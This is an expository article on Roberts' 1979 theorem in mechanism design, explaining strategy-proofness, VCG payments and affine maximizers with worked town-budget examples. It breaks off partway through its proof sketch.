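# Roberts' theorem: why strategy-proof choice among three or more options must maximise a weighted sum

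## Choosing together when people can misreport

Roberts' theorem is a result in mechanism design, the part of economic theory that deals with making rules for group decisions when only the members know what they want. Kevin Roberts proved it in 1979. It concerns a group that must choose one of several options and can charge its members money or pay them. When there are three or more options and people may value them in any way at all, a rule leaves nobody with a reason to lie only if it picks the option with the highest weighted sum of reported values, perhaps with a fixed bonus added for some options. Economists call such a rule an affine maximizer.

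*Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, a textbook chapter by Nisan, describes elections, auctions, markets and government decisions, such as whether to build a bridge, as ways of combining many people's preferences into a single outcome. Whoever runs the decision has to ask people for their preferences, and people who know how their answers will count may misreport them.

### Values, rules and honest reports

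The group must choose exactly one of the possible outcomes, which are called options or alternatives. A person's value for an option is the amount of money it is worth to them, and v_i(a) is person i's value for option a. A social choice rule is a function that takes everyone's reported values and returns one option. The domain is the set of values that people may have. It is unrestricted if a person's value for any option can be any real number, including a negative one.

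Mishra and Sen (2018), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, use the example of a city planner who could build an opera house, a school or a park. We can work through the numbers with a smaller town of three residents, Ana, Ben and Chen, which can build a park, a library or a pool.

| | Park | Library | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Chen | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 12 | 14 | 12 |

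An obvious rule is to add up each column and build whatever has the highest total. That is the library, with 14.

Ana would rather have the park. Suppose she claims it is worth 13 to her and reports everything else truthfully. The park's total rises to 15, the town builds it, and Ana gets something worth 10 to her instead of 4. Chen can do the same by claiming 12 for the pool. If both of them exaggerate, the park and the pool tie at 15 and the library, which is worth the most to the town, comes last. Ben, who was content with the honest result, now has a reason to exaggerate too.

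A rule is strategy-proof if honest reporting is a best policy for each person, whatever the others report. (This property is also called "truthful" or "dominant-strategy incentive compatible".) The standard is demanding because Ana must have nothing to gain from lying even if she knows exactly what Ben and Chen have reported, and even if they are lying themselves. There is a separate literature on a weaker standard, under which honesty is a best policy only on average.

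Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule*, give two reasons for imposing a requirement as strong as strategy-proofness. If people vote strategically, the rule works on distorted inputs and no longer produces the outcomes its designers intended. Strategic voting also burdens voters, who must study everyone else's wants and tactics when it is hard enough to work out their own wants. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, add that with a strategy-proof mechanism the planner need not understand anyone's psychology beyond basic self-interest. They warned, however, that although such mechanisms have "an enormous superficial appeal", in far too many economic settings none gives a satisfactory outcome.

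### What voting can do without money

In a majority vote between two options, voters have no reason to misreport their preferences. If the options are a park and a library, a vote for the one you like less can only help it win. With three options, voters can have a reason to misreport. Zeckhauser (1973), in *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality*, describes a voter who ranks the candidates A, B, C in a race where A has little support. That voter may well vote for B to avoid wasting the vote, and the ballot then doesn't show the voter's true first choice.

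A cleverer voting rule will not fix this. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved what is now called the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, in 1973 and 1975. Suppose that people may rank the options in any order, no money changes hands, chance plays no part, and at least three options are attainable, meaning that each would win under some set of ballots. Then the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships, in which one particular person's favourite always wins. The options must be attainable because a town could print three names on the ballot and ignore one, which leaves an ordinary vote between two.

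Nisan derives the theorem from an earlier one by Kenneth Arrow about methods that turn everyone's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. Arrow considered methods with two properties: if everybody has the same ranking, the group's ranking matches it, and the group's order between any two options depends only on how people order those two. He proved that every such method copies one person's ranking. Nisan starts from a strategy-proof voting rule and builds a group ranking from it. To compare the park with the library, we move both to the top of everyone's ranking, keep each person's order between the two, and see which one the rule elects. Because nobody can gain by lying, the resulting group ranking has both of Arrow's properties. It therefore copies one person's ranking, and the voting rule must always elect that person's top choice.

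Voters can still gain by misreporting when ballots record strength of preference, which rankings leave out. In range voting, for example, each voter grades every candidate from 1 to 10 and the highest total wins. Dasgupta and Maskin consider a voter who thinks two candidates are both quite good and would honestly give them 8 and 7. The voter can better help the first one win by giving them 10 and 1. Capping the scale at 10 doesn't prevent this, since the voter can use the whole scale to express a small difference.

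More generally, suppose Ben's and Chen's reports are fixed, and Ana can send either of two sheets of numbers that put the three options in the same order, with no ties. The rule chooses the park if she sends the first sheet and the library if she sends the second. Suppose her order puts the park above the library. If the second sheet is the true one, she gets the library by being honest and the park by sending the first sheet, so she lies. If her order puts the library above the park, the same argument works with the sheets swapped. A strategy-proof rule can therefore depend only on the order of Ana's numbers. When she claims 13 for the park, her numbers 13, 4, 0 have the same order as 10, 4, 0, but the rule that adds up values treats the two reports differently.

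Dasgupta and Maskin (2019), in *Elections and Strategic Voting*, prove the result for a very large electorate by switching one group of like-minded voters at a time, which requires a rule that is proof against groups as well as individuals. The step for a single voter does not need that assumption. Once the numbers are eliminated, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to the rankings that remain. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, had already proved a broader theorem, which covers every procedure without an element of chance, whatever the participants write, say or do in it. Procedures that use lotteries are somewhat less restricted.

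### Adding payments

Payments give people something to lose by exaggerating. The usual model is quasi-linear utility, in which a person's wellbeing is the value they place on the chosen option minus what they pay. If the town builds the library, which Ana values at 4, and charges her 2, her utility is 4 − 2 = 2.

Quasi-linearity assumes that what an option is worth to someone does not depend on how much money they have left. Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, describe a voter who violates this assumption. The voter would pay $22 to have B instead of C and $32 to have A instead of B, but only $50 to have A instead of C, because spending the first $22 leaves the voter poorer and more careful with the rest. Quasi-linearity would require $54. The assumption also makes it possible to avoid the impossibility in the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem.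 Once there are payments, an outcome is an option together with a list of charges, and if people could rank those outcomes in any order, the impossibility would return. For this reason, Dasgupta and colleagues class quasi-linear preferences as a restricted domain.

Not every payment makes people report honestly. If residents had to pay whatever they reported for the winning option, they would understate their values instead of overstating them as they would without payments. Ana, who values the library at 4, would pay 4 if she reported honestly and so gain nothing. If she reported 2.5, the library would still win, by 12.5 to 12, and she would gain 1.5.

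The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, gets it right. It picks the option with the highest total value and charges each person the loss that their presence causes the others. Tideman and Tullock trace the idea to William Vickrey, who described it for markets in private goods in 1961. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves arrived at similar schemes in the early 1970s, unaware of each other's work or Vickrey's. We find each resident's charge by leaving that resident out and adding up the values of the other two.

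| Left out | Park | Library | Pool | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 10 | 12 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Ben | 12 | 7 | 9 | 12 − 7 = 5 |
| Chen | 10 | 11 | 3 | 11 − 11 = 0 |

Without Ana, the town would build the pool, which is worth 12 to Ben and Chen together. With her, it builds the library, which is worth 10 to them, so she pays the difference of 2. Without Ben, the town would build the park, which is worth 5 more to Ana and Chen than the library, so he pays 5. Chen pays nothing, because the town would build the library even without him.

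If Ana lies again by claiming 13 for the park, the park wins. Ben and Chen get a total of 2 from it, but they would have got 12 from the pool, so Ana pays 10. The park is really worth 10 to her, so her utility is 0, compared with 2 when she reported honestly.

None of this depends on the particular numbers. Write S(a) for the total that everyone except Ana reports for option a, and M for the largest of these totals. If the town ends up with option a, Ana pays M − S(a), and her utility is

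v(a) − (M − S(a)) = [v(a) + S(a)] − M,

where v(a) is her true value. She has no influence over M, which depends only on the others' reports. All she can affect is which option the town builds, and she wants the one for which v(a) + S(a) is largest. If she reports honestly, that sum is exactly the total the rule maximises. A lie that leaves the choice alone leaves her charge alone too, and a lie that changes the choice moves the town to an option where the sum is no higher. The argument makes no use of the size or sign of anyone's value or of the number of options. It doesn't assume that Ben and Chen are honest, either. So it holds on the unrestricted domain.

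The rule can also be seen as a price list. Given what Ben and Chen have reported, Ana can have the park for 10, the library for 2 or the pool for nothing, and the rule picks the option with the highest value in her report after subtracting its price. Nisan shows that every strategy-proof mechanism with payments works like this. Each person faces a price for each option that their own report cannot change, and the mechanism always selects an option that is best for that person at those prices.

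Tideman and Tullock point out limits to this guarantee. It protects against only one liar at a time. If Ana and Ben agree to add 10 each to their reports for the library, the library wins by so much that neither report alone changes the outcome, and both charges fall to zero. Returning the money to the voters can also give them a reason to lie. The charges total 7 when everyone is honest, and if the town returns this in equal shares, Ana gains by reporting 2.5 for the library. Her own charge stays at 2, but her lie raises Ben's to 6.5 and Chen's to 0.5, so the total grows from 7 to 9 and her share of it from 2.33 to 3. Tideman and Tullock conclude that the money must be wasted or given to people outside the vote, though they think equal shares would do little harm with more than a hundred or so voters.

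VCG can add to Ana's payment any amount that depends only on what Ben and Chen report without changing her incentives. Nisan shows that, for the rule that picks the highest total on an unrestricted domain, every strategy-proof payment scheme is the one above plus amounts of this kind.

A town might want a different rule. It might count Chen's values double because his part of town has gone without for years, in which case the pool wins with 21. It might want the option that leaves the least satisfied resident as well off as possible. Nisan mentions sellers who want revenue, designers who want some form of fairness, and computing problems in which finding the highest total would take far too long, so an approximation must be used instead. A social choice rule is implementable if some payments exist that make it strategy-proof, and VCG shows that one rule, choosing the highest total, is implementable.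 Replacing the forms with a more elaborate procedure, such as several rounds of bidding, would not make more rules implementable. If a procedure gives each person a best strategy whatever the others do, an organiser can collect honest values, play those strategies on everyone's behalf, and reach the same choice with the same payments.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem settled which rules are strategy-proof without money, and Mishra and Sen describe Roberts' theorem as its counterpart for quasi-linear utility. Roberts worked out which rules, besides picking the option with the highest total value, payments can make strategy-proof.

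## What the theorem says

Under Roberts' theorem, the planner can choose only the weight given to each person and a fixed bonus or penalty for each option.

Here is the exact statement. Suppose a group must choose one of finitely many options, and there are at least three. Everyone has quasi-linear utility, and a person's value for any option can be any real number. The social choice rule is deterministic, and every option is attainable. If some payments make this rule strategy-proof, then it is an affine maximizer. In other words, there are weights w_1, …, w_n, none of them negative and not all of them zero, and a fixed number c(a) for each option a, such that the rule always picks an option with the highest score

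w_1 v_1(a) + w_2 v_2(a) + … + w_n v_n(a) + c(a).

The number c(a) is the option's offset. The planner has to fix the weights and offsets in advance, because they cannot depend on what anyone reports. Multiplying them all by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every offset, does not change the choice. So in a town with three residents and three options, a strategy-proof rule is determined by four numbers and a way of breaking ties.

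### The conditions

The unrestricted domain is the most demanding condition. Ana could value the pool at a million or minus a million, regardless of how she values the park or how Ben and Chen value any option. Most practical problems exclude some values. In Nisan's example of a single-item auction, each bidder's value is zero for every outcome in which someone else wins. Roberts' conclusion does not automatically follow in such a setting.

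The theorem requires at least three options because other strategy-proof rules, including the majority vote, exist for choosing between two. Only attainable options count towards the three. If the town's form also listed a golf course that the rule never chose, we could cross it off and apply the theorem to the rest, as long as at least three were left.

With infinitely many options, there may be no highest score. If the park could be any size and Ana valued every extra hectare at 1, a rule that counted only her values could not pick a size, because a larger park would always score higher. Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky (2012), in *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains*, point out that this is awkward for economists, who usually treat the amount of a public good as a continuous quantity. They prove that the conclusion still holds if the park can be any size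 from zero to ten hectares and residents' values can be any continuous function of its size.

A rule is deterministic if the same reports always lead to the same choice. Many statements of the theorem leave this condition implicit by defining a rule as a function, but *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) lists it explicitly. Without it, the town could toss a coin to decide whether to double Ana's values or Ben's. Both rules are strategy-proof, so nobody gains by lying however the coin lands, but no single set of weights describes the result. Nisan also defines a weaker requirement for lotteries, under which honesty is best only on average over the coin tosses. This is enough to make honesty the best choice for people who don't mind risk and can't find out how the coin landed before they report.

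The theorem puts no condition on the payments, which can be of any size and go in either direction, so even a planner with an unlimited budget for subsidies cannot implement any other rule.

### A town that counts Ana twice

Suppose the planner gives the pool an offset of 5 and counts Ana's values twice because she has a child too young to fill in a form.

| | Park | Library | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
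| Ana's values, doubled | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Ben's values | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Chen's values | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Offset | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Score | 22 | 18 | 17 |

The town now builds the park instead of the library. To find Ana's charge, we leave out her row. The park then scores 2, the library 10 and the pool 17, so without her the town would build the pool. Her presence lowers the others' total by 17 − 2 = 15 points. Each unit of Ana's value adds 2 points to a score, so she pays 15/2 = 7.5. The park is worth 10 to her, so her utility is 2.5.

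Dividing by her weight is essential. If Ana had to pay all 15, the park would leave her worse off by 5, and she would do better to report zero for everything and get the pool for free.

Ben and Chen pay nothing, because the town would build the park even if either of them were absent. The same calculation gives each resident's price for each option.

| Price for | Park | Library | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
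| Ana | 7.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 11 | 8 |
| Chen | 0 | 5 | 12 |

Chen would like the pool, which is worth 9 to him. He could get it by claiming it is worth more than 14, but he would then pay 12 and end up with −3, whereas he has 2 with the park.

The park is the best buy for each of the three residents at their own prices. Any strategy-proof mechanism must choose an option with this property, which helps to explain why so few rules are strategy-proof. The other two residents' reports set each resident's prices, yet the same option must be the best buy for all three under every possible table of values.

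Carbajal and colleagues suggest that an offset can represent effects on outsiders or the welfare of future generations, which the members' own preferences may not capture. An offset can also represent a cost. Nisan treats the cost of a public project as the value of one more player, the government, whose values everyone already knows. A negative offset has the same effect, but it doesn't raise the money. Nisan shows that if a town builds a project exactly when its total value exceeds its cost, and never leaves a resident worse off, no strategy-proof payments can recover the cost.

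### The payments and why honesty is best

The charge has a general formula. Write S_i(a) for option a's score with person i's values left out, and M_i for the largest of these partial scores. If the rule picks option a, a person with a positive weight pays

p_i = (M_i − S_i(a)) / w_i.

That person's utility is then

v_i(a) − p_i = [w_i v_i(a) + S_i(a) − M_i] / w_i,

where v_i is their true value. The first two terms in the bracket add up to the full score of option a at the person's true values, and the person's report affects neither M_i nor w_i. So, as with VCG, the person is best off when the rule picks the highest score at their true values, which is what an honest report achieves.

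With these charges the town never pays anyone, and a person whose values are all zero or more never loses by taking part. If every weight is 1 and every offset is 0, these are the charges of the VCG mechanism.

As in VCG, each person's payment can include an added amount that depends only on the others' reports. Nisan proves that if a domain forms a single connected piece, any two payment schemes that make the same rule strategy-proof can differ only by such amounts.

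The scores are linear in people's values, apart from the fixed offset, but the choice is not. If Ana's value for the park rises from 0 and nothing else in the table changes, the park's score rises by 2 for each unit. The town keeps choosing the library until her value reaches 8, and then it switches to the park. Because of the offsets, scaling everyone's values by the same factor can also change the choice. If everyone's values were a quarter of what they are, the scores would be 5.5 for the park, 4.5 for the library and 8 for the pool, so the pool would win.

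### Fair-sounding rules that fail

A town that cares about its least satisfied resident might choose the option whose lowest value among residents is highest. With the original values, this rule picks the library, where the lowest value is 3, compared with 0 for the park and the pool. No payments can make the rule strategy-proof, even though it sounds fair.

Two people are enough to show this. They choose among x, y and z. Both always value z at 0, and the second person always values x at 14 and y at 10.

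| | x | y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person's values, case 1 | 11 | 12 | |
| Lower of the two people's values | 11 | 10 | x |
| First person's values, case 2 | 6 | 6.9 | |
| Lower of the two people's values | 6 | 6.9 | y |

The first person's prices for x and y can depend only on the second person's report, so they are the same in both cases. In case 1 the rule picks x, although the first person values y more by 1. For honesty to be best, y must cost at least 1 more than x. Otherwise the first person would report the numbers from case 2 and get y. In case 2 the rule picks y, which the first person values more by 0.9. For honesty to be best here, y can cost at most 0.9 more than x. Otherwise the first person would report the numbers from case 1 and get x. No pair of prices meets both requirements.

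Between the two cases, the first person's value for y fell by 5.1 and their value for x fell by only 5, yet the choice moved to y.

A planner who wants strong feelings to count for more might add up the squares of people's values. Suppose the second person values x at 3 and y at 0. If the first person values x at 0 and y at 2, the sums of squares are 9 for x and 4 for y, so x wins. If the first person values x at 10 and y at 10.5, the sums are 109 and 110.25, so y wins. For the first person to report truthfully, the price of y would have to exceed the price of x by at least 2 in the first case and by at most 0.5 in the second.

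Both failures come from two possible reports by a single person. According to Nisan, whenever no payments can make a rule strategy-proof on an unrestricted domain, some person has two possible reports that require contradictory prices. Roberts' theorem therefore guarantees that such a pair exists for every rule on that domain with three or more attainable options that is not an affine maximizer. Nisan mentions that both rules can be implemented on narrower domains where a single number describes each person's values, as in an auction of one item.

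### People whose weight is zero

Roberts claimed that the converse also holds, meaning that every affine maximizer is implementable. Carbajal and colleagues show that this can fail when a person's weight is zero and options tie. The payment formula divides by the person's weight, so it is undefined when that weight is zero.

In their example, a rule always picks one of the first person's favourite options, breaking ties by picking the one the second person likes least. Suppose the first person, Ana, values the park and the library at 10 each and the pool at 0. The second person, Ben, prefers the library to the park, so the rule picks the park. The rule always maximises Ana's value, so it is an affine maximizer with a weight of 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben. But Ben can get the library by pretending to prefer the park.

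Charging Ben doesn't help. If he prefers the library by 7, the library must cost him at least 7 more than the park for him to report truthfully. If he prefers the park by 1, the library must cost him at least 1 less than the park. His prices cannot depend on his own report, so no prices meet both conditions.

Nath, in *Game Theory and Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, requires that a person with zero weight have no influence on the choice, even in a tie, and that person then pays nothing. This removes any reason to lie, but it is stricter than necessary. Ben would also have no reason to lie if the rule gave him whichever of the tied options he preferred.

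The exact condition, from Carbajal and colleagues, is that the rule must be a lexicographic affine maximizer. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, where the second letter counts only if the first letters are the same. The condition concerns which options people without a positive weight can bring about by changing their reports while everyone else's reports stay fixed.

- If there is only one, their reports make no difference and nothing more is needed.
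- If there are two, the rule must give them a strategy-proof way of choosing between those two.
- If there are three or more, the rule must again be an affine maximizer, with a new set of weights for the remaining people and new offsets. Anyone whose weight is still zero faces the same test in a further round.

With this correction, a rule that meets the theorem's other conditions is implementable if and only if it is a lexicographic affine maximizer. A referee told Carbajal and colleagues that Rozenshtrom had already found both the problem and its solution in a 1999 master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The correction doesn't change the harder half of the theorem, which says that every implementable rule is an affine maximizer. It matters only when options tie exactly, which is rare if values can be any real number.

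### Equal weights, dictators and the loss of payments

Nath lists the main special cases. Equal weights and no offsets give the rule that picks the option with the highest total value. A weight of 1 for one person and 0 for everyone else, with no offsets, gives a dictatorship.

Mishra and Sen call a rule neutral if it does not depend on the options' names. Unequal offsets treat options differently, so in the neutral version of the theorem they disappear and the rule maximises a weighted sum of values. If a town also wants to treat all its residents alike, the weights must be equal, and the only rule left is to choose the option with the highest total value.

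Without payments, the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships. This is the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, and Roberts' theorem gives a short explanation of it. A rule that is strategy-proof without payments is also implementable, with every payment set to zero, so it must be an affine maximizer. If Ana has a positive weight, she can get any option by reporting a large enough value for it. Because she pays nothing, she will report honestly only if doing so always gets her a favourite option. The same is true of anyone else with a positive weight, but two people may have different favourites, and the rule cannot always give both of them a favourite. So only one person has a positive weight, and that person always gets a favourite option.

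The charges allow more than one person's values to affect the choice. Ana's price of 7.5 for the park reflects what Ben and Chen would have gained from the pool, along with the offset, and it gives her no reason to exaggerate in order to get a different result.

### How economists and computer scientists received it

Roberts published the theorem in a volume of workshop papers edited by the economist Jean-Jacques Laffont. In *Nash and Dominant Strategy Implementation in Economic Environments*, Laffont and Maskin (1982) called Roberts' paper "an important paper", but for a different result. Economists had hoped to implement more rules by requiring only that each person's strategy be best given what the others actually do (a Nash equilibrium). Roberts had shown that this weaker requirement allows no additional rules if preferences are unrestricted and the rule always names a single outcome.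 Laffont and Maskin studied quasi-linear preferences over the level of a public good, a narrower domain on which weighted sums are not the only possibility.

Mishra and Sen later described the theorem as "seminal", and value it mainly because it gives a formula for implementable rules. Jean-Charles Rochet had characterised these rules in 1987 by a far more general condition, which applies to any domain and any set of options. But a planner can only use that condition to test a given rule, not to see what implementable rules look like in general. Mishra and Sen regard the question of which narrower domains also allow a formula as fundamental and open.

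The same question matters to computer scientists because they need to know whether payments can make their fast approximate rules strategy-proof. Nisan's chapter places most of the interesting computing problems between the unrestricted domain and the domain where one number describes each person, and describes the area between them as "still wide open".

Roberts' 1979 theorem is easy to confuse with his 1980 theorem, which is about turning people's utilities into a single social ranking of the options. Hammond (2021), in *Roberts' weak welfarism theorem*, found a counterexample to the 1980 theorem and repaired it with a slightly stronger continuity condition. That work is about combining preferences that are already known and does not affect the 1979 result.

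Several authors have since looked for simpler proofs of the 1979 theorem. In *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*, Dobzinski and Nisan called the original proof "somewhat 'magical'" and divided the argument into separate parts that they hoped others could adapt to auctions and scheduling.

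## How the proof works

The charges in the previous section make an affine maximizer strategy-proof, apart from the problem with ties. The harder half of Roberts' theorem is the converse, that if some payments make a rule strategy-proof, then some weights and offsets must reproduce its choices. *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem* (Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan, 2009) gives two arguments for this. The one presented first here keeps the main idea of Roberts' original proof but needs a much simpler construction.

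Suppose an affine maximizer picks x. Then x's score is at least as high as the score of any other option y, which we can write as

w_1 [v_1(x) − v_1(y)] + … + w_n [v_n(x) − v_n(y)] ≥ c(y) − c(x).

The left side contains only differences between one person's values. Call v_i(x) − v_i(y) person i's lead for x over y, which is negative if the person prefers y. The proof assumes only that payments make the rule strategy-proof and that every option is attainable. For each pair of options x and y, we plot the combinations of people's leads with which x can win. The proof shows that the border of each plotted region is a straight line (a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent if there are more than two people) and that all the borders are parallel. Their slope gives the weights and their positions give the offsets.

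The proof may use only the rule's choices, but we can check its steps on a rule whose formula we know. Suppose Ana and Ben choose among the park, the library and the pool without Chen. Their rule doubles Ana's values and gives the library an offset of 3 and the pool an offset of 9.

### One person changes a report

Fix what everyone except Ana reports. She then faces a price p(x) for each option x, which her own report cannot change. Suppose the rule picks x if her values are v, and y if her values are v′. Honesty is best for her in both cases, so

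v(x) − p(x) ≥ v(y) − p(y),

v′(y) − p(y) ≥ v′(x) − p(x).

If we add the two lines, the prices cancel, and what remains is

v′(y) − v(y) ≥ v′(x) − v(x).

Weak monotonicity means that if Ana's new report moves the choice from x to y, her value for y must have risen at least as much as her value for x. The rule that favours the least satisfied resident broke this condition in the previous section's example.

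The rest of the proof follows from weak monotonicity and the freedom to fill in a table of values however we like, with no further use of payments or honesty.

### Everyone changes at once

The proof uses a property called positive association of differences to get from weak monotonicity, which concerns one person, to a result about the whole group. Suppose the rule picks x, and then each person's value for x rises by more, or falls by less, than their value for every other option. The rule must still pick x.

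We can show this by replacing the old reports with the new ones, one person at a time. If the choice moved from x to another option y when Ben's report changed, weak monotonicity would require Ben's value for y to have risen at least as much as his value for x. But we assumed that it rose by less, so the choice stays at x after every replacement.

A rule can have this property without being implementable. An example is the rule from the previous section, which picks one of Ana's favourite options and breaks ties against Ben. If the chosen option's value to Ana rises relative to every other option, it becomes her only favourite, so the rule still picks it. Such rules don't affect the proof, which only has to derive the formula from strategy-proofness.

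### Comparing two options at a time

Positive association of differences applies only if x has gained on every other option. We need a version that compares only x and y, however the other options have changed. Suppose the rule picks x at table U, and everyone's lead for x over y is larger at table V than at U. Then the rule does not pick y at V, though it may pick a third option. Carbajal and colleagues call this property monotonicity in differences.

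Suppose the claim failed and the rule picked y at V. We then fill in a bridge table where everyone's lead for x over y lies between their leads at U and at V, and everyone's value for every other option is extremely low. For example, if the leads for the park over the library are 2 for Ana and 0 for Ben at U, and 4 and 3 at V, the bridge table could have leads of 3 and 1, with the pool worth minus a million to both.

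From U to the bridge table, x gains on every other option for everyone, so the rule picks x at the bridge table. From V to the bridge table, x's lead over y shrinks for everyone, so y gains on x, and y also gains on all the other options. The rule must therefore also pick y at the bridge table, which is a contradiction because it can pick only one option.

The argument depends on being able to make the other options as bad as we like. Carbajal and colleagues give an example in which people's values do not allow this. Three people each want one unit of a good, and three units are available. Each person's price is the sum of the other two people's values minus 10. A person who values a unit at more than their price gets one and pays that price. Nobody can influence their own price, so honesty is best. If each person values a unit at 9, the price is 8 and all three get one. If each values it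 at 11, the price is 12 and nobody does. Everyone's lead for "all three get a unit" over "nobody gets a unit" has grown from 9 to 11, yet the choice has moved from all three to nobody. No bridge table exists because these people care only about their own unit, so each must value the outcome in which all three get a unit exactly as much as one in which only they and one other person do.

### A map for each pair of options

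For any pair of options x and y, each table gives a list of everyone's leads for x over y. With two people, the list is a point on a plane, with Ana's lead on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis. The territory of x against y, written T(x, y), is the set of points where both leads are larger than they are at some table where the rule picks x. With more people, the lists have more entries, but the definition is the same.

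The territory isn't empty, because x is attainable. If a point is inside, all points close enough to it are inside too. Increasing anybody's lead from a point inside also keeps us inside.

By monotonicity in differences, the rule never picks y at a table whose leads for x over y lie in T(x, y).

If a point is outside T(x, y) and we reduce everyone's lead for x over y by any amount, however small, the rule picks y at some table with the reduced leads. To find such a table, we give x and y the reduced leads and make every other option z so bad that everyone's lead for x over z is larger than at some table where the rule picks x. By monotonicity in differences, the rule doesn't pick z. It doesn't pick x either, because then the original point would lie in T(x, y). The rule therefore picks y.

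So x's territory and y's territory do not overlap, and together they cover the whole map except the border between them, where ties can go either way.

In Ana and Ben's case, the territory of the park against the library contains the points where twice Ana's lead plus Ben's lead is more than 3. The two options are level on the border, which runs through (0, 3), (1, 1) and (2, −1). At (0, 3), Ana is indifferent and Ben prefers the park by 3. At (2, −1), Ana prefers the park by 2 and Ben prefers the library by 1. The proof has not yet shown that a border must be straight, so it could still bend or run in steps, as long as it never slopes upwards.

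### Where the third option comes in

For any three options x, y and z, if a list of leads α lies in T(x, y) and a list β lies in T(y, z), then α + β lies in T(x, z).

Territories don't include their edges, so we can reduce α and β slightly and stay inside them. We then fill in a table with the reduced α as the leads for x over y and the reduced β as the leads for y over z, and make all other options very bad. The rule can't pick y, because the leads for x over y lie in x's territory. It can't pick z, because the leads for y over z lie in y's territory. It can't pick any of the bad options either, so it picks x. Each person's lead for x over z is the sum of their leads for x over y and y over z, so the rule has picked x at leads slightly below α + β, which puts α + β in T(x, z).

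Here is such a table for Ana and Ben.

| | Park | Library | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Score | 11 | 10 | 9 |

The park leads the library by 2 and 0, which is enough for the park to win. The library leads the pool by 1 and 5, which is enough for the library to beat the pool. Adding these leads gives the park leads of 3 and 5 over the pool, which is also enough.

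With two options we have no such table, so the proof fails. For a majority vote by three people, the territory consists of the lists in which at least two leads are positive. It contains (1, 1, −10) and (1, −10, 1) but not their sum, (2, −9, −9). This is why strategy-proof rules for two options need not be affine maximizers.

### Finding the offsets

Suppose everyone has the same lead t for x over y. If t is high enough, the list of leads lies in T(x, y), because t exceeds everyone's lead at some table where the rule picks x. If t is low enough, the list lies outside, because the rule also picks y at some table. Let g(x, y) be the value of t at which the list crosses the border. For Ana and Ben, g(park, library) = 1, because 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. Similarly, g(library, pool) = 2 and g(park, pool) = 3.

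That 1 and 2 add up to 3 is no accident. Since the territories of x and y meet at the border, g(y, x) = −g(x, y). The addition of territories gives

g(x, z) ≤ g(x, y) + g(y, z).

The same inequality with y and z exchanged is g(x, y) ≤ g(x, z) + g(z, y). Because g(z, y) = −g(y, z), we can rearrange this as

g(x, z) ≥ g(x, y) + g(y, z),

so the two sides are equal.

One number per option therefore describes all the pairs. Any option can be the starting point. If it is the park, let h(park) = 0 and h(a) = g(park, a) for every other option a. Then g(x, y) = h(y) − h(x) for every pair. Here h is 0 for the park, 1 for the library and 3 for the pool. Multiplying these numbers by a factor that depends on the weights gives the offsets.

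### One territory for every pair

Next, we subtract g(x, y) from every lead so that the border on each map passes through the origin, and call the shifted territory S(x, y). Uniform leads above zero now lie inside S(x, y), and uniform leads below zero lie outside. The addition rule still holds for the shifted territories because the shifts add up in the same way as the leads.

The set S(x, y) is the same for every pair of options. If a list α is in S(x, y), it stays in S(x, y) when we subtract a small enough amount from every entry. The list with that amount in every entry is in S(y, z). The two lists add up to α, so α is in S(x, z). The same argument with y and z exchanged shows that everything in S(x, z) is also in S(x, y), so replacing the second option of a pair doesn't change the set. A similar argument works for the first option. Reversing a pair doesn't change the set either, because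 we can get from (x, y) to (y, x) by replacing one option at a time, through (z, y) and (z, x). This again requires a third option. We call the common set S.

In the example, all the maps now show the points where twice Ana's lead plus Ben's lead is more than zero.

If α and β are in S, so is α + β. If α is outside S and β is smaller than α in every entry, then the opposite list −β is in S. A list and its opposite are never both in S.

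These imply that if α is in S, so is α/2. Suppose α/2 were outside S. Then for any list β smaller than α/2 in every entry, −β would be in S. The sum of −β with itself, −2β, would then also be in S, so 2β would not be. But S contains every list close enough to α, including 2β if we choose β close enough to α/2. So α/2 must be in S.

By halving and adding, we find that S contains a quarter of α, three quarters of α, five eighths of α and so on. Because S has no edge points, it also contains the multiples between these, and so every positive multiple of α. Any point on the straight line between α and β is a positive multiple of α plus a positive multiple of β, so it lies in S too. S is therefore convex, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

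This step excludes any rule that treats strong feelings differently from weak ones. Suppose that, after the shift, a lead of 1 for Ana just outweighs a lead of −1.5 for Ben. Then a lead of 10 for her outweighs −15 for him, and 0.1 outweighs −0.15. Ana's leads trade against Ben's at the same rate at every scale. A rule that adds up squared values has no fixed rate, so no payments could make it strategy-proof.

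### A straight border gives the weights

The origin isn't in S, because it is its own opposite. The separating hyperplane theorem says that if a point lies outside a convex set, we can draw a straight line through the point so that the whole set is on one side. (In three dimensions the line becomes a plane, and in more dimensions a hyperplane.) In algebra, this means that numbers w_1, …, w_n exist, not all zero, such that

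w_1 α_1 + … + w_n α_n ≥ 0

for every list α in S. These are the weights.

None of the weights can be negative. *Separating Hyperplane Theorems* (Border, 2016) explains why this holds for any set that extends upwards without limit. If Ben's weight were negative, we could keep raising his lead. The list would stay in S, but the weighted sum would eventually fall below zero.

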